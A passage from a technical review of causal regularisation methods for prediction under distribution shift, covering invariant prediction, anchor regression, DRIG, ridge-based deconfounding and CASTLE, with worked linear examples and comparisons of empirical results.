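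Explanation regularisation, which penalises feature attributions that differ from the ones people consider right, belongs in the third row. A result by Janzing belongs in the fourth. According to *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020), it shows that a preference for simpler models can sometimes help a model trained on observational data to predict what happens under interventions. Some methods fall between rows. Lin and colleagues' method, for example, infers the environments from extra information such as the time or place of each observation, so it works only if that information is related to the changes that matter.

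### Is causal structure necessary?

Developers would have to use some method of this kind if only causal models could cope with distribution shift. Fokoué (2026) presents a theorem to that effect in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*. According to the theorem, any model that uses a feature whose relation to the target varies between environments has a higher worst-case error than the best model based on causal features.

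Pfister and colleagues' example contradicts this when the shifts are limited. The relation between $X_2$ and the target varies between environments, yet with shifts of up to 10, a model that gives $X_2$ a weight of 1/102 has a worst-case error of 0.990, against 1 for the causal model. If shifts can be of any size, the theorem's conclusion holds in this example, because the model's error includes the term $b^2c^2$, where $b$ is the weight on $X_2$ and $c$ is the size of the shift. This term grows without limit as $c$ increases unless $b$ is zero. Bühlmann gives the general result that, in linear models, the causal weights minimise the worst-case error over arbitrarily strong changes that leave the target's mechanism unchanged.

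Fokoué's proof also assumes that a feature with a stable relation to the target must be "invariant and hence causal". Suppose that in the same example nothing disturbs $X_2$ ($c$ is always 0) and only the distribution of $X_1$ changes. A model that gives each feature a weight of 0.5 then has an error of 0.5 in every environment, half that of the causal model, even though $X_2$ is an effect of the target rather than a cause.

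Pfister and colleagues use the term "stable blanket" for the set of features that gives the best stable predictions, which can include effects of the target as well as causes. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, study people who change their own features in response to a model. For example, an insurer's customers might choose a different colour of car to get a lower premium, without becoming any less likely to make a claim. Kühne and colleagues prove that, for two common kinds of goal such people might have, a model based on the stable blanket does at least as well as one based on the causal parents. But the insurer has to know which features customers can change, because it is unsafe to use an effect of the target that they can manipulate.

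Fokoué's first simulation does not show that causes are necessary either. The feature labelled causal is a noisy measurement of a hidden cause and does not itself affect the target. When the spurious feature's relation to the target reverses, the ordinary model's error rises to about 18 times its training error, while the "causally adjusted" model's error rises by only 6%. But only the adjusted model receives the confounder as an input.

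Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a stronger theorem with clearer conditions. They consider a decision-maker that is told what has changed in its environment and must choose well without further training. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To make good decisions there, she needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

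The proof recovers this knowledge from the decisions alone. It varies the mixture of interventions, finds where the best decision switches, and uses these switching points to calculate the causal relations among all the variables that affect the outcome. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered causal model is only approximately right and may lack some weak causal links.

The theorem requires good decisions under every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment. A local intervention changes a variable regardless of the others' values, for example by fixing it or adding a constant to it. The theorem also assumes that the decisions do not affect the environment, and excludes some finely tuned cases. A chest X-ray network that must work at ten more hospitals faces a far smaller set of shifts, so the theorem doesn't show that it needs a full causal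 model. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still require some causal knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (2025) adds that an agent needs strictly less knowledge of its environment to handle new goals than to handle new environments.

Even when causal knowledge is necessary, training may not provide it. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data fit more than one causal model, an agent cannot learn from the data which model is right, however strongly its training rewards robustness.

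## Does causal regularisation work when there are data from several environments?

Take Pfister and colleagues' example again, in which $X_1$ is a cause of the target and $X_2$ an effect, but let the shift in $X_2$ be random:

$$Y=X_1+\varepsilon_1,\qquad X_2=Y+\varepsilon_2+S$$

The noise terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent of each other and of $X_1$, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the first environment, $S$ is always 0. In the second, $S$ is an independent random shift with mean 0 and variance 1, as when a hospital measures $X_2$ with a less precise machine. Least squares gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ weights of 1/2 and 1/2 in the first environment and 2/3 and 1/3 in the second, while the causal weights are 1 and 0.

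Statisticians have developed several linear methods that use differences between environments. Some are designed to find the causal weights, and others only to predict well in new environments.

### Finding the causal weights

Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, tests sets of features for stability. One version fits a regression to the pooled data using only the features in a set, then tests whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. In the example, $X_1$ alone passes and any set with $X_2$ fails. But the empty set also passes, because $Y$ has the same distribution in both environments. The method returns only the features that belong to every passing set, so here it returns none. It would return $X_1$ if the second environment had changed $X_1$ as well.

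Researchers don't need to know which variables changed between environments, or how. However, 20 features have more than a million subsets to test, and a hidden variable that affects both the target and one of its causes can make even the correct subset fail.

Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, avoid both problems by assuming more about how the environments differ. Their method relies on inner-product invariance: under the causal weights, the average product of each feature with the prediction error is the same in every environment. Subtracting one environment's averages from the other's then gives one equation per feature. With $\Delta$ for the difference in an average, the equations here are

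$$w_1\,\Delta(X_1^2)+w_2\,\Delta(X_1X_2)=\Delta(X_1Y)$$

$$w_1\,\Delta(X_1X_2)+w_2\,\Delta(X_2^2)=\Delta(X_2Y)$$

Suppose the second environment also adds an independent shift with variance 1 to $X_1$. This shift carries through to $Y$ and $X_2$, so the equations become $w_1+w_2=1$ and $w_1+2w_2=1$, and the only solution is $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$. A hidden variable that affects both $X_1$ and $Y$ doesn't change this result, because its contribution is the same in both environments and cancels out. Measurement errors in the features also cancel out if their distribution is the same in both environments.

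For this to work, the shifts must be additive, be uncorrelated with the noise, and not act on the target directly. They must also affect enough of the features. When only $X_2$ shifts, the equations reduce to $0=0$ and $w_2=0$, which do not determine $w_1$. The estimates are also unstable when the environments are similar. If the shift in $X_2$ had a variance of only 0.01, the second equation would be $0.01\,w_2=0$, and a sampling error of 0.05 on the right-hand side would change the estimate of $w_2$ from 0 to 5.

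### Anchor regression

Causal weights can also be a poor choice for prediction, even when a researcher knows them exactly. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, show this with a hidden variable $H$ that affects both a feature and the target:

$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$$

$A$ is an anchor, a recorded variable that nothing else in the system affects, such as the hospital or the experimental batch. Here $A$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the other terms are independent with variance 1. The causal weight on $X$ is 1, but least squares gives 5/3 because $X$ is also correlated with $H$.

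Anchor regression splits the prediction error $r=Y-bX$ into its average for each value of the anchor, $\bar r_A$, and the remainder. It then chooses $b$ to minimise

$$E\big[(r-\bar r_A)^2\big]+\gamma\,E\big[\bar r_A^2\big]$$

With $\gamma=1$ this is least squares. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on errors that differ systematically between environments. The penalty on mean errors that corrected Pfister and colleagues' example with fixed shifts was of this kind. In the present example the solution is $b=(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. The table shows the mean squared error when a fixed shift in $X$ replaces the anchor's effect:

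| Model | Weight on $X$ | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares ($\gamma=1$) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma=5$) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| Causal weight | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that anchor regression minimises the model's largest possible error under shifts of up to a certain size in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data. In this example, $\gamma=5$ covers shifts in $X$ of up to $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24.

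The theorem still holds if the anchor affects the target or the hidden variable directly, but the weights then need not approach the causal ones as $\gamma$ grows. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applies the method to patient data and accepts this loss of causal inference in exchange for robustness.

The causal weight also does not protect against shifts in the hidden variable $H$. A shift of $t$ in $H$ adds $4t^2$ to the causal model's error but only about $1.8t^2$ to the least-squares error, which was already lower before the shift. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report the same ordering in a similar example, at every size of shift.

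In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, anchor regression gives the same weights as least squares on the pooled data, 0.6 and 0.4, for any value of $\gamma$. The shift in $X_2$ has a mean of 0, so every model's mean error is 0 in both environments and there is nothing to penalise.

### Penalising the difference in risk

Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, compare the environments' mean squared errors instead, which also picks up changes in variance. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are a model's errors, or risks, in the two environments, their objective is equivalent to

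$$R_1+g\,(R_2-R_1)$$

where $g$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, $R_2-R_1$ is simply $w_2^2$, so the penalty is a ridge penalty on the second weight alone. The developer does not have to know in advance which feature is spurious, because the second environment provides that information.

The best weights sum to 1, so let $b$ be the weight on $X_2$ and $1-b$ the weight on $X_1$. The objective is then

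$$(1-b)^2+b^2+g\,b^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad b=\frac{1}{2+g}$$

Setting $g=0$ gives least squares on the first environment, and $g=\tfrac12$ gives least squares on the pooled data. As $g$ grows, the weights approach 1 and 0.

In a new environment where the shift in $X_2$ has variance $a$, the model's risk is $(1-b)^2+(1+a)\,b^2$. For least squares from the first environment this is $0.5+a/4$, and for the causal predictor it is always 1. The causal predictor therefore wins only when $a$ exceeds 2, twice the variance of the shift seen in training. Intermediate values of $g$ give a compromise:

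| Variance of the new shift | Least squares ($g=0$) | $g=2$ | $g=8$ | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 1.25 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 30 | 8.00 | 2.50 | 1.12 | 1 |

A model trained with penalty $g$ has lower risk than the causal predictor until the variance of the shift exceeds $2+2g$. A developer who knew $a$ in advance would do best to choose $g=a$.

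Kania and Wit prove that this objective equals the largest risk over all shifts up to $g$ times as strong as the one in the training data, where a shift's strength is its mean square. This holds because the shift is uncorrelated with the noise, so a shift $k$ times as strong adds $k(R_2-R_1)$ to the risk. Their proof assumes that one environment has no shift and that the shift does not act directly on the target.

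They also compared the method with the causal Dantzig on real data. One task was to predict the quantity of fish sold at New York's Fulton market from the price. They trained on Mondays, Tuesdays and Thursdays, with fair and stormy weather as the two environments, and tested on Wednesdays. Another task was to predict the activity of one yeast gene from that of ten others, with and without gene deletions. Their method had the lower error in all 1,000 resamples of the Wednesdays and in all 25 test sets of yeast data.

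Their method approaches the causal Dantzig as $g$ grows, so these results show that stopping short of that extreme reduces error when data are limited. They don't show an advantage over least squares. *Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients* (2023) extends the approach to more than two environments and to some non-linear systems.

### Many environments, and shifts in the target

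Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a broader method called distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), which they published in its final form in 2026. It takes the environment with the smallest risk, $R_0$, as a reference and adds a weighted sum of the other environments' excess risks:

$$R_0+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e\,(R_e-R_0)$$

The weights $\omega_e$ sum to 1. With two environments, this is the objective of the worked example, with $g=\gamma\omega_2$. Shen and colleagues allow shifts in the features, the target and hidden variables, and still prove a worst-case guarantee. Anchor regression is the special case in which only averages shift. With two environments, anchor regression protects against shifts in at most two dimensions, however many variables change. DRIG can protect against shifts in every direction if the second environment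 adds variation to all the variables.

DRIG's guarantee requires a reference environment whose shifts are no larger than the others' in any direction, although Shen and colleagues partly relax this requirement. The guarantee also covers only directions in which the training environments differ. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies cases where the training data do not fully determine the worst-case risk. In these cases, DRIG is optimal for very small new shifts but not for larger ones.

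As $\gamma$ grows, DRIG approaches the causal weights only if the shifts affect all the features but not the target or hidden variables. Shen and colleagues stress that the robustness guarantee holds even when these conditions fail.

They also suggest a way to choose the strength of the penalty. A hospital that wants to predict patients' heart rates two days after admission has new patients' features immediately but must wait for the outcomes. The features alone can reveal part of the shift. In the worked example, if $X_1$ varies as much as before, the variance of $X_2$ in the new environment exceeds its variance in the first by exactly $a$, so the developer can set $g=a$ without any labels. If the target has shifted too, the developer needs a few labelled cases.

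Shen and colleagues trained on 784 intensive-care patients from four regions of the United States and predicted the heart rates of 67 patients at a hospital in Boston. DRIG had a lower error than least squares fitted to the pooled data, but anchor regression did not. This is modest evidence because the test set was small and came from one hospital.

### A guarantee without a causal model

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, by Berarducci and colleagues, drops most of the remaining assumptions. Its method needs two environments, but both may contain shifts. The target may also shift, and the relation between the features and the target may be non-linear or differ between the environments. The predictor is still a weighted sum, but its terms can be non-linear functions of the original features.

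Without a reference environment, the difference in risk is no longer a safe penalty. Suppose one environment adds a shift with variance 1 to $X_1$ and the other adds one to $X_2$. The difference is then

$$R_1-R_2=(1-w_1-w_2)^2-w_2^2$$

Weights of −9 and 10 make this −100, and more extreme weights make it lower still. A method that minimised it would be rewarding large errors in the second environment. Berarducci and colleagues therefore replace it with

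$$R_\Delta^+(\beta)=(\beta-\beta^\star)^{\top}G_\Delta^+\,(\beta-\beta^\star)$$

Here $\beta$ is the vector of weights, and $\beta^\star$ is the point at which the slope of the original difference is zero, which is 1 and 0 in this case. $G_\Delta$ holds the differences between the environments in the average squares and products of the features. The plus sign means that its negative eigenvalues become positive, so the penalty grows in every direction in which the environments differ. The full objective is

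$$\tfrac12\,(R_1+R_2)+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,R_\Delta^+$$

With $\gamma=0$ this is least squares with equal weight on the two environments. In the example where only $X_2$ shifts, it gives the same weights as before, with $g=(1+\gamma)/2$.

The worst-case guarantee concerns second moments, the average squares and products of the features and the target. Let $M_e$ be the matrix of these for a new environment, $M_+$ the sum of the two training matrices, and $M_\Delta^+$ the matrix that corresponds to the penalty. The objective equals the largest risk over all environments that satisfy

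$$M_e\preceq\tfrac12 M_++\tfrac{\gamma}{2}M_\Delta^+$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that no weighted sum of the variables has a larger average square under the left-hand matrix than under the right-hand one. The error of a linear model is a weighted sum of the features and the target, so its average square can't exceed the bound, and a normal distribution whose second moments match the right-hand side reaches it. This argument holds whatever the causal relations between the variables are. But a developer can't fully check the condition for a new environment before collecting labels there.

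A large $\gamma$ leads to the causal weights only under additional conditions:

- **Stable average:** the average of the target, given its causal parents, is the same linear function of them in every environment.
- **Inner-product invariance:** under the causal weights, the average product of each feature with the error is the same in every environment.
- **Enough variation:** the environments differ in every direction of the features, so that $G_\Delta$ has an inverse.

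The last condition fails when only $X_2$ shifts. The penalised weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ still approach 1 and 0, because least squares without $X_2$ happens to give $X_1$ its causal weight. If a hidden variable affected both $X_1$ and $Y$, the weight on $X_2$ would still approach 0, but the limiting weight on $X_1$ would include the hidden variable's influence.

### A stable predictor that is not causal

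Berarducci and colleagues show how far apart the robust and causal answers can be. In their example, a hidden variable $H$ affects $X_1$ and the target, and $X_2$ is an effect of the target:

$$X_1=H+\varepsilon_1,\qquad Y=X_1+H+\varepsilon_Y,\qquad X_2=-Y+\varepsilon_2$$

The second environment adds shifts to all three observed variables, with means of 2 for $X_1$, 3 for $Y$ and 1 for $X_2$. The shift in $Y$ also has the largest variance, 4, compared with 1 for the others. The causal weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 1 and 0, but as $\gamma$ grows, the weights estimated from a limited sample approach 0.44 and −0.92. With unlimited data they would approach about 0.59 and −0.90, which is about as far from the causal weights.

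The shift in $Y$ explains this. It does not come through $X_1$, so a model that uses only $X_1$ misses it entirely. But $X_2$ responds to $Y$ and so records the shift, and a weight near −1 on $X_2$ recovers most of it. The risks calculated from the equations are:

| Weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Risk in the first environment | Risk in the second environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (causal) | 2 | 15 |
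| 0.44 and −0.92 (stable) | 1.06 | 2.26 |

The stable predictor does better than the causal one in both environments, but its weights would badly mislead anyone who wanted to change $Y$. Setting $X_2$ by hand would not affect $Y$, yet a faithful explanation of this model would give $X_2$ a high score. The predictor's stability also depends on which variables shift next. An additional shift in $X_2$ alone, with variance $a$, would add about $0.85a$ to the stable predictor's risk and nothing to the causal one's.

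### Predicting gene activity under new interventions

Large experiments on cells provide hundreds of real environments for testing these methods. Replogle and colleagues disrupted genes one at a time in human retinal cells and measured the activity of the other genes. Shen's and Berarducci's teams each took ten highly active genes from these data and predicted one gene's activity from that of the other nine.

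Shen and colleagues trained on 11,485 undisturbed cells and on ten environments, each with one of the ten genes disrupted. They then picked the 50 test environments where least squares, trained on undisturbed cells alone, did worst. DRIG's largest error there fell as $\gamma$ rose, and levelled off once $\gamma$ passed about 5. DRIG also did better than anchor regression in most of these environments, which suggests that the disruptions changed variances as well as averages. Testing on the hardest environments is fair for a worst-case method, but it does not show how DRIG performs in a typical new environment.

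Berarducci and colleagues tested their method on all 417 environments that they had not used in training. Their training data were the same undisturbed cells and 1,120 cells in which the experimenters had disrupted one of four predictor genes. They then repeated the test with only 100 cells from each training environment:

| Training data | Chosen $\gamma$ | Test environments where least squares had the lower error |
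|---|---|---|
| All 12,605 cells | 1.93 | 75.3% |
| 100 cells per environment | 0.28 | 22.8% |

With all the cells, least squares usually did better, but mostly by small margins, and causal regularisation did better by larger margins in a few environments. The worked example shows the same pattern when most new shifts are small and a few are large. By the team's approximate classification, the guarantee covered 121 of the test environments even at $\gamma=0$, and the chosen $\gamma$ extended it to another 77, which left more than half of the test environments outside it.

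With few cells, the least-squares weights are noisier, and Berarducci and colleagues suggest that comparing environments adds useful information. However, the chosen penalty was weaker in this case, and they compared it only with unpenalised least squares. Ridge regression also makes the weights less noisy, so without a comparison to ridge it is unclear how much of the gain came from the causal penalty's particular form.

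The way they chose $\gamma$ may also have contributed to the poor result with all the cells. They used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing, and picked the value with the smallest held-out $R_\Delta^+$. This criterion measures stability and ignores accuracy. In the worked example it equals the squared weight on $X_2$, so with enough data, minimising it would always lead to the causal end, however small the future shifts. In two of the team's simulations where the limit was causal, cross-validation gave 30, the largest value they allowed.

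### Finding causes in a light tunnel

To see whether the method can identify causes, Berarducci and colleagues used data from a causal chamber, a physical device built for testing causal methods. It is a tunnel with a coloured lamp, small LEDs, polarising filters and light sensors, and its designers know which parts affect which. The target was the infrared reading at one sensor. Five of the 17 features are direct causes of that reading: the lamp's red, green and blue settings and the two LEDs beside the sensor.

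The data came from 53 environments with 1,000 measurements each, and the team trained a model on each of the 1,378 possible pairs. They represented each feature by three curved terms and tested whether its three weights were jointly different from zero. In 521 pairs, cross-validation chose $\gamma=0$, which makes the method identical to least squares. In the other 857, the averages were:

| Measure | Least squares | Causal regularisation |
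|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of direct causes detected) | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| Specificity (share of other features correctly rejected) | 0.641 | 0.681 |

With causal regularisation, the models wrongly selected an average of about 3.8 of the 12 features that are not direct causes, compared with 4.3 with least squares. Both methods found about 3.2 of the five direct causes. The improvement in specificity was statistically significant ($p\approx10^{-12}$), while the drop in sensitivity was not ($p=0.095$). But each environment appears in many pairs, so the 857 results are not independent and the first p-value is too small.

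Both methods also selected irrelevant features far more often than they should have. Berarducci and colleagues used a 5% significance level, at which a correct model would wrongly select about one in 20 irrelevant features, but even causal regularisation selected nearly one in three. This may be because the curved terms did not match the physics of the tunnel, or because the estimated uncertainties were too small.

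The team argues that the benefit should be small here because the sensor reading does not affect any other variable in the tunnel, so none of the features is an effect of the target. Least squares can then find much of the right structure by itself, because once a model includes the five direct causes, the other features add no information about the reading. The light tunnel therefore did not test the method on the problem in the worked example, where an effect of the target improves predictions until something disturbs that effect.

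## Does causal regularisation work with data from a single environment?

Many developers have data from only one source, such as a hospital or a survey. Without a second environment for comparison, a causal penalty must rely on an assumption about how the causes are arranged. One approach assumes that hidden causes act in no particular pattern, and applies an ordinary ridge penalty more strongly than prediction requires. Another searches the data for a causal graph and penalises models that depart from it.

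### Why ridge regression can reduce confounding

The penalty in ridge regression normally guards against overfitting, in which a model picks up chance patterns in a small sample. With unlimited data there are no chance patterns, so the penalty no longer helps prediction. In *Causal Regularization*, which shares its title with Kania and Wit's paper, Janzing (2019) argues that the penalty can still improve estimates of causal effects.

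Suppose that two independent hidden variables, each with variance 1, affect both the features and the target:

$$X_1=2Z_1,\qquad X_2=\tfrac12 Z_2,\qquad Y=X_1+X_2+Z_1+Z_2$$

Both causal weights are 1. But $Z_1=X_1/2$ and $Z_2=2X_2$, so least squares gives weights of 1.5 and 3. The error is larger for $X_2$ because $X_2$ varies so little that a small change in it accompanies a large change in $Z_2$.

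When features are uncorrelated, ridge regression multiplies each weight by $v/(v+\lambda)$, where $v$ is the feature's variance. With $\lambda=1$, it multiplies the first weight by 0.8 and the second by 0.2, so it shrinks the weights most where confounding does the most damage. The table compares the squared distance from the causal weights in three cases:

| Causal weights | Effects of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ on $Y$ | Least-squares weights | Ridge weights | Least-squares error | Ridge error |
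|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 3 | 1.2 and 0.6 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 and 1 | −1 and −1 | 0.5 and −1 | 0.4 and −0.2 | 4.25 | 1.80 |
| 1.5 and 3 | None | 1.5 and 3 | 1.2 and 0.6 | 0 | 5.85 |

The top and bottom rows produce identical data, since $Y=1.5X_1+3X_2$ in both. Ridge regression helps in one case and does harm in the other, so justifying it requires an assumption about which is more likely. Janzing assumes that causal effects do not tend to align with the directions in which the features vary least. Under this assumption, large weights in those directions are a sign of confounding.

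Janzing reached this idea through an analogy with overfitting. If $a$ holds the causal weights and $E$ is everything else that affects the target, least squares returns

$$a+\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\Sigma_{XE}$$

where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the features and $\Sigma_{XE}$ their covariance with $E$. In a small sample, $\Sigma_{XE}$ differs from zero by chance, while under confounding it differs from zero because hidden variables affect both. Janzing proves that, in a suitably constructed model, the errors have the same distribution in both cases. A penalty that reduces one error therefore reduces the other. The same argument covers lasso regression, which penalises the absolute values of the weights rather than their squares.

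### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Developers usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which cannot work here. The held-out cases contain the same confounding as the training cases, so a model that uses this confounding predicts them better. In the example, the least-squares weights predict held-out cases perfectly, while the ridge weights have a mean squared error of 1.8, so cross-validation would choose no penalty.

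Janzing instead estimates how strong the confounding is, with a method that Janzing and Schölkopf (2018) had proposed in *Detecting non-causal artifacts in multivariate linear regression models*. If $\tilde a$ holds the least-squares weights, the confounding strength is

$$\beta=\frac{\lVert\tilde a-a\rVert^2}{\lVert\tilde a-a\rVert^2+\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

The confounding strength $\beta$ is 0 without confounding and 1 when the features have no effect on the target. In the top row of the table it is 4.25/(4.25 + 2) = 0.68. A researcher doesn't know $a$, but can measure how far $\tilde a$ leans towards the directions in which the features vary least, and find the $\beta$ that best explains that lean. This estimate requires many features, because a vector of only two weights can point in almost any direction by chance. Janzing's algorithm then estimates the length of the causal weight vector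 from $\beta$ and raises $\lambda$ until the penalised weights have that length.

The result depends on the features' units. Rescaling both features in the example to a variance of 1 would remove the low-variance direction, and with it all the information about confounding. Janzing acknowledges this problem but has no general rule for when to rescale.

The algorithm worked well on simulated data with 30 features and 1,000 cases. Janzing counted a run as a success if the weights were clearly closer to the causal ones than both the least-squares weights and all-zero weights were, and as a failure if they were clearly further away than either. With ridge regression, the algorithm succeeded in 69% of runs and failed in 8%, while cross-validation succeeded in 8% and failed in 56%. However, the simulations drew the causal and confounding effects at random, exactly as the method assumes.

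Two tests used real data. In one, a laptop screen showed a nine-pixel image captured by a webcam, and a light sensor in front of the screen measured the brightness. Two LEDs driven by the same random voltage acted as the confounder, one shining on the webcam and the other on the sensor. The algorithm clearly improved the estimates in three of 12 cases and made none worse. The other test predicted the taste of red wine from 11 chemical measurements. Dropping alcohol from the data introduced confounding, because alcohol affects the taste and correlates with other ingredients. Janzing and Schölkopf believe the complete data are free of confounding. If so, the relative error fell from about 0.8 to 0.45 with ridge regression and 0.35 with lasso.

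*A Consistent Estimator for Confounding Strength* (Rendsburg, Vankadara and colleagues, 2022) later showed that the estimate of confounding strength is generally biased unless there are far more cases than features. The estimate uses the average of the inverse variances of the features, which comes out too large by a factor of $1/(1-d/n)$ for $d$ features and $n$ cases. With 30 features, that factor is 2.5 for 50 cases but only 1.03 for 1,000. The paper derives a corrected estimator, which still relies on Janzing's assumption and recovers only the strength of the confounding, not the causal weights.

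### A bound that depends on symmetry

Janzing also proved a guarantee for non-linear models. It limits how much worse a model can do when someone sets the features by intervention than when they arise naturally:

$$\text{interventional loss}\ \le\ \text{observational loss}+b\sqrt{V\,k\,\frac{d_{\text{corr}}+1}{\ell}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of hidden variables, $V$ is the variance they add to the target, and $b$ is a limit on how far any model in the class can be from the true effect. The correlation dimension $d_{\text{corr}}$ measures how many different patterns of hidden influence the class can pick up. The constant $k > 1$ controls how likely the guarantee is to hold.

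The proof assumes that the hidden variables' combined effect on the target is equally likely to point in any direction, whatever their effects on the features. With many hidden variables and a simple class of models, the confounding then looks like random noise that no model in the class can fit. The result suits a trait affected by thousands of small influences better than it suits the hospital tags on chest X-rays, where the hospital is a single confounder. With only one confounder, the fraction under the square root is at least 1, so the guarantee is weak. Researchers also can't observe $\ell$, $b$ or $d_{\text{corr}}$. Janzing expects the result to offer qualitative insight rather than usable numbers, and he asks readers not to cite the analogy with overfitting without stating its assumptions.

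### When the best causal penalty is smaller

Janzing conjectured that estimating causal effects generally calls for a stronger penalty than prediction does. Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, worked out when this is true. They studied linear models whose features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and defined confounding strength slightly differently. If $\Gamma$ is the part of the least-squares weights $\tilde a$ that comes from confounding, their measure is

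$$\zeta=\frac{\Gamma\cdot\tilde a}{\tilde a\cdot\tilde a}$$

With unlimited data and features of variance 1, ridge regression divides every weight by $1+\lambda$. The best it can do is keep the causal share of the weights, $1-\zeta$, so

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}=1-\zeta,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \lambda=\frac{\zeta}{1-\zeta}$$

The best causal penalty is therefore 0.25 when $\zeta$ is 0.2, and 4 when it is 0.8. The best penalty for prediction is zero in both cases. If $\zeta$ is 1 or more, the best causal penalty is infinite, because weights of zero are closer to the truth than any weights estimated from the data.

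But $\zeta$ can also be negative. For example, if doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, a regression understates its benefit, and shrinking the weight makes the estimate worse. Vankadara and colleagues prove that the best causal penalty is then smaller than the best predictive one, and can be zero or negative. In a study with half as many features as cases and a signal four times as strong as the noise, the best predictive penalty is 0.125. The best causal penalty is zero or less once $\zeta$ falls to −0.5, where the causal effects are about one and a half times as large as the regression suggests.

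If causal and confounding effects are unrelated, as Janzing assumes, and there are many features, $\zeta$ lies between 0 and 1, so the conjecture holds. This result is harder to use in practice because Vankadara and colleagues' formulas assume uncorrelated features with equal variance, and Rendsburg and colleagues show that in that case the data contain no information about confounding strength.

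### What one dataset reveals about a causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and contains no loops. Data from one environment can rule out some graphs by showing which variables are independent, and which become independent once another variable is known. But tests of independence can't distinguish between the graphs $A\to B\to C$, $A\leftarrow B\leftarrow C$ and $A\leftarrow B\to C$, because in all three, $A$ and $C$ are associated but become independent once $B$ is known.

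The graph $A\to B\leftarrow C$ produces a different pattern of associations. Blood pressure, for instance, depends on how much blood the heart pumps and how strongly the vessels resist it. Suppose these two causes vary independently across all patients. They are still associated among patients with the same high pressure, because those whose hearts pump less blood must have higher resistance. A search algorithm that detects this pattern can orient both arrows towards blood pressure.

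*On Learning Necessary and Sufficient Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that independences in observational data generally do not identify a single graph. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class, which researchers draw as one graph in which some lines have no direction.

Even this requires assumptions, as Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) explain in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*. One of them, faithfulness, rules out effects that cancel exactly, as when a drug raises blood pressure by one route and lowers it equally by another. Nobody can fully test faithfulness from the data. Stronger assumptions can make it possible to determine every arrow. One such set is linear effects, non-normal noise and no hidden common causes. Another is linear effects and normal noise whose variance is known or the same for every variable.

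### Learning the graph and the predictor together

Kyono, Zhang and van der Schaar (2020), in *CASTLE*, train a predictor and a causal graph at the same time. Their method learns to predict every variable from the others, and treats the weights as the arrows of a graph. Let $\tilde X$ hold the target and the $d$ features, and let each column of $W$ hold the weights for predicting one variable, with $w_Y$ the target's column. In the linear version, training minimises

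$$\frac1N\lVert Y-\tilde Xw_Y\rVert^2+\lambda\left[\frac1N\lVert\tilde X-\tilde XW\rVert^2+\bigl(\operatorname{tr}e^{W\circ W}-d-1\bigr)^2+\beta\lVert W\rVert_1\right]$$

The terms have these roles:

- **Prediction:** the squared error for the target.
- **Reconstruction:** the squared error for all the variables, each predicted from the others.
- **No loops:** a quantity that is zero only if the arrows form no loops. For two variables that predict each other with weights of 1, it is about 1.18. If either weight is 0, so is the penalty.
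- **Sparsity:** the sum of the absolute weights, which favours a graph with few arrows.

The non-linear version uses a small network for each variable, with shared hidden layers, and derives the graph from the first-layer weights.

Kyono and colleagues compared CASTLE with nine alternatives, including ridge and lasso penalties and dropout, which switches off random units during training. CASTLE's mean squared error on simulated data was 0.77 with 500 cases, against 0.79 for the best alternatives, and 0.68 against 0.69 with 5,000 cases. Results on real data varied more. CASTLE's error was 0.246 on a set of Facebook posts, against 0.372 for the next best method, but these errors varied by about 0.15 between training runs. On data about communities, the errors were 0.326 and 0.327. On hotel ratings from Las Vegas, adding noise to the inputs did very slightly better than CASTLE.

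These gains in held-out accuracy are consistent, but they don't show that CASTLE avoids spurious features or that its graphs are right. Part of the gain may come from learning several related tasks in one network, which can help even if some arrows in the graph point the wrong way. Kyono and colleagues say that their aim is accuracy rather than causal discovery, and that CASTLE will rely on a non-causal feature rather than the causes if it predicts the target much better. CASTLE therefore offers little protection against structural failure, where the most accurate model has to use a spurious feature.

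### Arrows that depend on the units

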